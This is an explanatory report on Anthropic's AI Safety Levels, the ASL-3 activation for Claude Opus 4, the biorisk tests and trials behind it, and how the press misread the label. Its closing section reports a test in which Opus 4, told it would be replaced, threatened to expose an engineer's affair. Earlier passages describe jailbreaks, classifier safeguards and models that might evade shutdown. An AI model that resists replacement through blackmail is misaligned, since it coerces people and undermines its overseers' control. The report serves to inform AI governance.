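# Named AI Safety Levels as a Shared Vocabulary for Developers, Regulators and the Public

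## What is an AI safety level, and what would a shared name be for?

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered label for a set of protections around an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the labels in September 2023, starting at ASL-1. Higher levels have stricter protections, for models with more dangerous abilities. Other developers grade similar dangers under different names. OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

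The labels come from long policy documents that few people outside the field will read, so a journalist or legislator who hears that a company has put a model under "ASL-3" has to judge largely from the name how worried or reassured to be. How much they can learn from the name depends first on the kind of promise it refers to.

### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

That promise is conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must wait if they are not ready. In his example, the "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The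 "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A safety level needs protections against both misuse and theft. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the refusal training, so even perfect refusals give little protection once somebody has copied the model. Anthropic's levels cover both risks, with what the company now calls a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft.

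Part of the appeal is political. Karnofsky argues that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they will never arrive can accept the same commitment. The first group expects it to bring important protections soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

The level of dangerous ability that triggers the "then" is a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the main options for this trigger. Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it can miss a small model with harmful abilities and catch a large harmless one. A limit on risk itself, expressed as the probability and size of a harm, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators set such limits using empirical data and well-understood failure modes, which AI developers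 lack. Most frameworks use capability, which the Forum describes as an indirect proxy for risk.

The indirectness matters when someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and some laboratory equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so the usual substitute, as Karnofsky described the field in 2024, is a set of much easier tasks. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, reported that its models passed most of the quick tests in biology. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results stayed ambiguous,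 partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. A company may therefore apply a level as a precaution, without having found that the model is dangerous.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out these commitments and its procedures for testing and making decisions. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, did much to originate this kind of policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR said that a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, and that adopting one should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when danger appeared. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not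 intend them to replace regulation.

Anthropic published its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that same month. Sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number had more than doubled within the year.

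The developers never agreed on what to call the documents. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, lists "preparedness frameworks", "safety frameworks" and "safety and security frameworks", then uses another term. The early documents also differed in structure. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tied particular capability levels to particular mitigations, while Google DeepMind had listed capability levels and left mitigations to be decided case by case.

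### The ladder of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled the levels in version 1.0 of its policy on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The levels covered only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that could not happen without it.

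| Level | Abilities of the model | Protection of the weights | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe: a chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers | Existing good practice, such as usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests |
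| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy | Security against non-state attackers, with theft expensive even for states | Stronger measures, including automated detection and intensive testing by experts |
| ASL-4 | Undefined, with a definition due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |
| ASL-5 and above | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

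Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought its rivals' best models were probably at the same level. It committed to testing for signs of the next level every three months, and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the point of concern. If a model came close to the next level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

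Anthropic deliberately left the higher ASLs undefined because they would cover systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist. The company compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". It guessed that at ASL-4, AI might have become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic warned that the final version would probably look very different. An outsider in 2023 could therefore learn from the scale that ASL-4 was more dangerous than ASL-3, but not by how much or in what respect.

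Anthropic nonetheless hoped that other frontier developers would adopt the system as a standard. When it announced the policy, it suggested that this might lead developers to compete to solve safety problems in a "race to the top".

### Three things a level can name

A level can describe how capable a model is, how risky it is, or which safeguards apply to it. In 2023 Anthropic used its levels in all three ways.

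In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic explained that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, though it was "colloquially useful" to apply the term to a model whose capabilities called for those measures. Elsewhere in the policy, it defined an ASL-3 model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, even if the model had been trained to refuse to use them, because a thief could remove the refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training. Another footnote defined the levels by risk relative to a baseline, so an unchanged model could move from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attack improved. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline so that one dangerous model could not be used to justify another.

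The sentence "this model is ASL-3" can describe a model's capability, its risk or its safeguards, so one listener can hear a warning where another hears reassurance. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it runs with no filters and weak security. The sentence is true of the model's capability and risk but false of its safeguards, because the ASL-3 protections are missing. If the developer then installs those protections and they work, the sentence becomes true of the safeguards and stays true of the capability. But the risk has fallen, so someone who reads the number as a grade of present danger would expect a lower one.

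Careful readers have also defined ASLs differently. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described ASL-3 as a kind of system, while *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original ASLs as names for the required mitigations. The first policy supports both readings. Anthropic narrowed the term to safeguards in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and introduced "Capability Threshold" as a separate term for the trigger. Under the 2024 text, reproduced in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a threshold can require a higher security standard without a higher deployment standard, or the reverse. Even under the narrower definition, readers therefore cannot always tell from the label alone which protections are in force.

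### Focal points

Nobody has the authority to impose one vocabulary on every AI developer, newsroom and parliament. If they come to share one, it may be because each expects the others to use it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate through such expectations. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had no agreed place, no way to communicate, and the other person had the same instructions. More than half of his respondents, who lived around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When asked to guess the time as well, nearly all of them chose noon.

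Grand Central was the right answer only because enough people expected each other to pick it. Schelling called such an option a focal point and thought it usually needed to be both conspicuous and unique. A couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several. When he gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. AI developers' labels currently look more like the crossroads, because there are several and none is the obvious choice.

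What seems obvious also depends on the person. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained that students in the 1950s often travelled to New York by train to meet their dates. When he asked later students the question, they almost never answered Grand Central. Similarly, a term that every AI safety researcher recognises may mean nothing to a legislator.

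People can converge on a choice even when it favours someone else. In one of Schelling's games, two players won money only if both named the same side of a coin. Matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 B players, 15 chose heads anyway, as did 16 of the 22 A players. Similarly, a company might adopt a rival's label, despite giving the rival some free publicity, if it expected everyone else to use that label.

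A safety label could be a focal point for language or for action. People say "ASL-3" because they expect to be understood, as they might say "category 5" of a hurricane. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had hoped its capability thresholds would also mark the points at which other companies and governments acted. Coordinating action is harder than sharing a term. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) describes a game in which two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one turns friendly, that player's payoff falls from 20 to 0. Myerson argues that moving everyone to the better outcome takes someone the players accept as a leader or authority, and a new pattern that nobody gains by deserting. A company that announces a level and adopts costly safeguards may not have that standing with its competitors.

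Choosing a safety label also differs from choosing a meeting place, where any station will do if both people go there. The label has to be true of the model as well as shared, and a whole industry could settle on the same name for protections that do not work.

### Four tests

For a label to work as a shared vocabulary, four things need to hold.

A shared name is useful only if people mean the same thing by it. The UK government's guidance on frontier AI, which Pistillo quotes, recommended thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Pistillo argues that the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with CBRN weapons, from OpenAI's first framework, falls short of this because reasonable observers could read it differently. People who use a public label must also agree on whether it describes capability, risk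 or safeguards.

The meaning of a shared name has to stay stable, or its changes have to be visible. Developers in a young field cannot freeze their definitions, and METR asked only that they avoid rushed or opaque changes. Anthropic promised in 2023 to record every update in the policy before putting it into effect. That helps people who read the policy, but someone who knows the label from a headline can go on using the old meaning for years.

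An outsider has to be able to check that a safety level applies, which means checking both that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are in place and working. Pistillo reports complaints that the frameworks are too vague to verify and too different to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an advocacy group grades AI companies, found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

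Finally, someone has to act on the label. At the least, the company itself delays a release or spends more on security because the level requires it. The label is more useful as a common language if a regulator, a customer or a competitor also acts differently when it applies. Such action is only useful if the people taking it understand the label. A customer who drops a model because "ASL-3" sounds dangerous has misunderstood the term, which refers to the protections around the model.

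## What does ASL-3 require, and why was it applied to Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had tried and failed to show that the model was safely below the threshold for these protections, but it had not found that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2, like every Claude model before it.

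The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which Anthropic defined in version 2.2 of its policy. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. Anthropic expected such a model to greatly increase the number of people who could do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. It did not quantify "significantly", and such vagueness is common in frameworks of this kind.

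CBRN-3 required both halves of ASL-3. Another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, required only the security half and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic was still studying cyberattacks and had set no threshold for them, so a model could have become very capable at hacking without automatically triggering ASL-3.

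### The deployment standard

The deployment standard required Anthropic to make a case that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The case had to cover seven topics, including the likely routes of attack, layers of defence, the speed of repairs and the terms for trusted users. It also had to include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did not specify how many hours of testing were needed, how much access testers should have or what counted as a pass.

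Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company installed. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, and generated artificial examples of each. More powerful monitors check conversations afterwards, too late to stop a reply, but they help the company find jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, and works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for them. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many similar attacks and trains a classifier to block them, aiming to close the gap within days or weeks. Organisations that pass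 a vetting process can get exemptions, because legitimate biologists may need information that the classifiers block.

These measures target "universal" jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the most worrying kind extracts detailed and accurate answers to most of the questions in a domain. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated questions. A jailbreak that works only once would therefore be of little use to someone who needs help for months.

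Anthropic said in its announcement that the deployment measures are not intended to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, to address jailbreaks that are not universal, or to keep the model from giving out single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. According to a footnote in the full report, the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

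Anthropic's own tests show the narrow scope of the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2025), which reports the testing of both models, says that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of a broad set of requests that broke the company's rules without the ASL-3 safeguards, and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked all the harmful answers to the biology prompts, but these were a small part of the whole. A parent or employer worried about other kinds of misuse would have learned almost nothing from the label.

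Anthropic expected that its first attempt at ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect". The bug bounty and other testing had already turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had found remedies.

### The security standard

The security standard required Anthropic to show that it was "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the model weights. These attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, hacktivists and the company's own employees, as well as state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

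The standard did not cover states that single out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what they could already do. This reasoning does not account for a state that steals the weights and shares them with others. Under a definition that Anthropic had revised eight days before the launch, the standard also did not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

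Anthropic put in place more than 100 new controls, many of them established practice at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic explained that under one of these controls, two-party authorization, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires after a limited time. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

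Limits on outgoing data are more unusual. The weights of a large model are so big that a thief has to move a lot of data out of the company's systems. If Anthropic restricts the rate at which data can leave, the theft takes longer and the unusual traffic exposes it. The company called its first limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so tight that even an attacker who had broken into most of its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

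The standard also included Anthropic's expectation that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security, one figure that an outsider could in principle check. The company reported 5.2%. For most of the rest of the standard, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own description. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic held several general security certifications. But the standard required only plans for audits, with the results going to management.

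### The decision rule

Anthropic had set out in advance how it would decide which standard a model needed:

1. The company runs quick tests to see whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed fully. A fourfold increase in effective compute counts, and so do six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.
2. If the model is notably more capable, the company assesses it fully. It works out the most likely routes to catastrophe, tests versions of the model without safety training, tries to draw out their full abilities, and forecasts how much better the results could soon become.
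3. Staff write up the case that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case succeeds.
4. If it succeeds, the model stays under ASL-2. If it fails, the company acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. It applies ASL-3 and checks that the model does not need ASL-4.

To use the lower standard, Anthropic must show that a model is safe enough for it. In a footnote to the policy, the company anticipated that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it could not rule out the risk. It would apply ASL-3 during that period. The ASL-3 label therefore covers both models that have crossed the threshold and models about which the company is unsure.

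Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a capability threshold but not that it has crossed it. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run because they usually compare people who have the model with people who do not. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 for both models and the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It could not rule out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4, so it released that model with the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

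Under the decision rule, a company that cannot rule out the threshold has to apply ASL-3, so "precautionary" does not mean that Anthropic did more than it had to. Anthropic encouraged that misreading in its announcement by noting that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. "Precautionary" better describes the preparations. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted them ready before they became necessary, and it wanted to start learning from their use. It also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

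### The evidence on the two models

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the published evidence concerns biological weapons. Anthropic did not run its own tests for the other three. It drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks, and on work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic does not publish the results of its work with that agency.

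Anthropic's most important biological test was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 on the same grading scheme. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

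| Test | Anthropic's yardstick | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Significant additional risk at 5× or more; acceptable risk at 2.8× or less | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task, carried out by the model | Below 50%, ASL-3 ruled out; above 80%, ASL-3 indicated | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, carried out by the model | Same as for the first | 72% | 63.5% |
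| Knowledge questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Three days of probing by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | Experts' judgement | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Neither decision followed automatically from these numbers, and two careful observers with the same table could have drawn the line in different places. In the planning trial, Opus 4 scored below 2.8 times, within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% line on both virology tasks, so those tests did not rule out ASL-3 for it either, yet it stayed under ASL-2. The company weighed the tests together, and the overall difference between the models was clear. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved differently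 in kind from any model they had tried before, while Deloitte's staff found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7.

The trial was also small. The control group's and the Opus 4 group's scores each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8 times. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, calls its analysis descriptive. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic had used an earlier version of the model that was probably weaker than the released one. It planned more testing but did not expect the conclusion to change.

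Other results did little to help Anthropic decide. On a practical virology test that includes images, both models beat the average expert score of 22.1%, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged safe to release under ASL-2. In another test, the models could complete parts of a process for getting around safety screening of DNA orders, but none could complete all of it.

### Epoch AI's critique

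Three weeks after the launch, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Ho and Berg found that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests did not show that the models were safe either.

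Part of the trouble was that the tests had become too easy for the models. About 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations were benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark, and models had matched or passed human experts on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg considered these high scores very ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard.

Ho and Berg could not tell what many of the remaining tests measured, because the companies published so little about them. In the planning trial for Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set the level of serious concern at five times the control group's performance. The control group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. No model could have reached it if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic had not explained how they could go higher. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but doubted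 that the range of possible scores was one of them. They also noted that companies have a reason to test too little or under-report, since a worrying result brings extra costs and delays. They suggested that tests by outside bodies might deserve more trust.

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons had a more basic objection, which the tests did not answer. They argued that making a weapon takes a well-equipped laboratory and manual skills learned through practice, and that a written plan is not evidence of either. Ho and Berg thought the objection had some merit, though perhaps less than its supporters believed, and that trials in real laboratories would probably be needed to settle it.

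Their verdict on Anthropic makes sense because the company's rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model doesn't need ASL-3. Weak evidence is a poor basis for calling a model dangerous, but it is enough to activate ASL-3 under this rule. The same rule makes the label less informative as models improve. Once the tests can't rule out danger for any strong model, a careful company has to apply ASL-3 to all of them, and the label no longer shows which ones are more dangerous.

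Anthropic conceded much of the criticism. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), the company called its planning trials "imperfect proxies" for the real world, but argued that they made it plausible that a model could help a malicious novice more than the internet could. It described the danger as improbable but very severe, so it did not want to wait for proof. It had also run a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks. The people with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to Anthropic that lack of hands-on experience might be a weaker barrier than many thought. It was helping to fund a much larger trial to find out more.

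### The laboratory trial

Anthropic supported the study through the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum. The forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The research non-profit Active Site ran the study. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

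For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, using safer materials, on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

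The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

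Too few people finished for the trial to measure small effects well. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35 times. AI may have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably did not help a great deal.

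Even the top of that range is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in 2025, which is some reason to think, in hindsight, that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3. But the comparison is loose, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, tested several companies' models together, and measured success at tasks, whereas Anthropic's trial had graded written plans. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since more practised users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

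The trial settled some disputes about what to expect. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also valued the new baseline for what novices can do on their own, which had been a major point of disagreement. Forecasters' estimates of biological risk grew closer after they saw the results and one another's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

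The result also confirmed that performance on computer-based tasks is a poor predictor of performance in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only computer-based tasks, found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. No comparable improvement appeared in laboratory work.

These results could not have guided the decision about Opus 4, because they came out almost nine months after its release. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was still running. Righetti concluded that companies should build their safeguards before trials show an urgent need, because safeguards take months to develop. That supports Anthropic's choice to activate ASL-3 early, even if a later trial suggests that Opus 4 might not have required it.

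The finding is also specific to the models of mid-2025. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so the participants' inexperience was only part of the explanation. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A week earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience as a safeguard. Active Site plans a new study of novices for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a MATS page for prospective research fellows.

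## How did the press and policymakers interpret the ASL-3 activation?

Many journalists covering the launch of Claude Opus 4 wrote that ASL-3 meant stricter safeguards. Several also presented it as a rating of how dangerous the model was, and some gave the impression that Anthropic had activated it because the model had attempted blackmail in a test. When a House committee questioned one of Anthropic's co-founders five weeks later, nobody mentioned the level.

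Few reports covered all four points a reader needed to understand the activation: ASL-3 is a set of protections, Anthropic had applied it as a precaution, it concerned CBRN weapons, and the policy was voluntary.

### Axios and the "four-point scale"

The day after the launch, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it had classified it as "a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale". The article said this meant the model posed "significantly higher risk", and that Anthropic had introduced extra safety measures as a result. Axios therefore treated the level as a grade of the model and the safeguards as a consequence of it.

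Under the policy in force that day, an AI Safety Level was a set of safeguards. Anthropic's glossary defined the levels as "technical and operational standards", and ASL-3 as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Inconclusive tests were therefore enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. Axios left out this uncertainty, so its readers had good reason to think Anthropic had tested the model and found it dangerous.

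Anthropic's 2023 table had five rows rather than four, and the last, "ASL-5+", was open-ended. Version 2.2 of the policy set out ASL-2 and ASL-3, left the contents of ASL-4 for a future update, and suggested that the most advanced AI research abilities might need even stronger security than ASL-4. Other journalists disagreed about which level was the highest. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model*, from a financial newswire, called ASL-3 the company's "highest-tier safety protocol", while Fortune (2025) gave that place to ASL-4. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), from a Zimbabwean technology site, used the more cautious phrase "highest internal safety level yet". People who hear "Level 3" want to know how many levels there are, but Anthropic had not finished the scale.

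Axios put "significantly higher risk" in quotation marks, but neither version of the policy defines ASL-3 in those words. The closest match is in the 2023 text, which listed "capabilities that significantly increase risk of misuse catastrophe" as one of the two conditions that made a model ASL-3. Anthropic then used the label for models as well as safeguards. Axios' reading was therefore close to a definition that the company had dropped seven months before the launch.

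Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. Even version 2.2 of its policy introduced the standards as ones that "correspond with a particular level of risk", so a journalist could fairly conclude that a higher level went with a higher risk. But Axios wrote that the level *meant* a higher risk, which the policy does not support.

The American Bazaar, a US news site, repeated several of Axios' sentences almost word for word but changed "a Level 3" to "a level three risk". Anthropic's chief scientist had told TIME that the company might lower the model's protections to ASL-2, which would leave fewer safeguards between the model and someone trying to misuse it. The American Bazaar reported instead that Anthropic might move the model to "risk level two" if further tests were reassuring. This wording makes a reduction in safeguards sound like good news about the model.

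Some journalists confused safety levels with levels of risk without taking the idea from Axios. Fortune reported that Anthropic was launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 "proactively" and had not ruled out that ASL-2 might be enough. In the next sentence, it said that models in the third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", which Anthropic had not established for Opus 4. The Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which accused the company of weakening an earlier promise, described test results as determining "the risk level of the model".

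### TIME's interview with Jared Kaplan

Perrigo gave the fullest account in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which TIME published on the day of the launch. He had interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. He introduced ASL-3 as the company's internal name for a set of safety measures, then described the main ones.

Kaplan explained the decision by saying that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was not sure it could rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. He said the case was too close to rule out the risk, but the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

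Perrigo also reported limits that the label does not convey. Kaplan said that Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop the worst misuses of biological weapons, not every misuse, such as those that might kill people without causing a pandemic. The company's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed after paying the finder $25,000.

The article also reported that Anthropic could change or abandon the policy at will, that the company alone judged whether it had complied, and that breaking the policy would carry no external penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Perrigo nonetheless described the policy as one of the few existing constraints on any AI company, and noted that Anthropic had kept to it so far.

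Even this careful article opened with the possibility that new AI models could help terrorists engineer a pandemic. It quoted Kaplan saying that Opus 4 had performed "significantly" better in the company's uplift trials than search engines or earlier models. It did not give the trial result or mention that the result fell within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. Readers learned that the company was uncertain, but could not tell how close the decision had been.

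Other outlets repeated Kaplan's explanation and Axios' wording. The American Bazaar used both, first describing Opus 4 as a "level three risk" and then reporting that Anthropic did not know whether the model was risky.

The distinction also puzzled people with a strong interest in the subject. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people follow AI safety, a reader of Obsolete's article asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had "reached ASL-3" from one that it was treating as if it had, because the answer might decide whether the company had technically broken its promise. People still spoke of models "reaching ASL-3", but that older expression did not fit the 2025 policy, under which a model could reach a capability threshold and the company could apply ASL-3.

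### The blackmail test

On the day of the launch, Anthropic also published a system card that covered both the choice of safety level and a more memorable experiment. Testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so 84% of the time even when the new system would have similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Fortune pointed out that the testers had designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, blackmail or replacement.

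The blackmail experiment was not the reason Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic did not mention blackmail when it announced the activation, and classifiers that look for information about weapons would not stop a model from threatening an engineer. Anthropic's policy mentioned the risk that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals, but as an example of a future risk for which the company expected to refine its framework.

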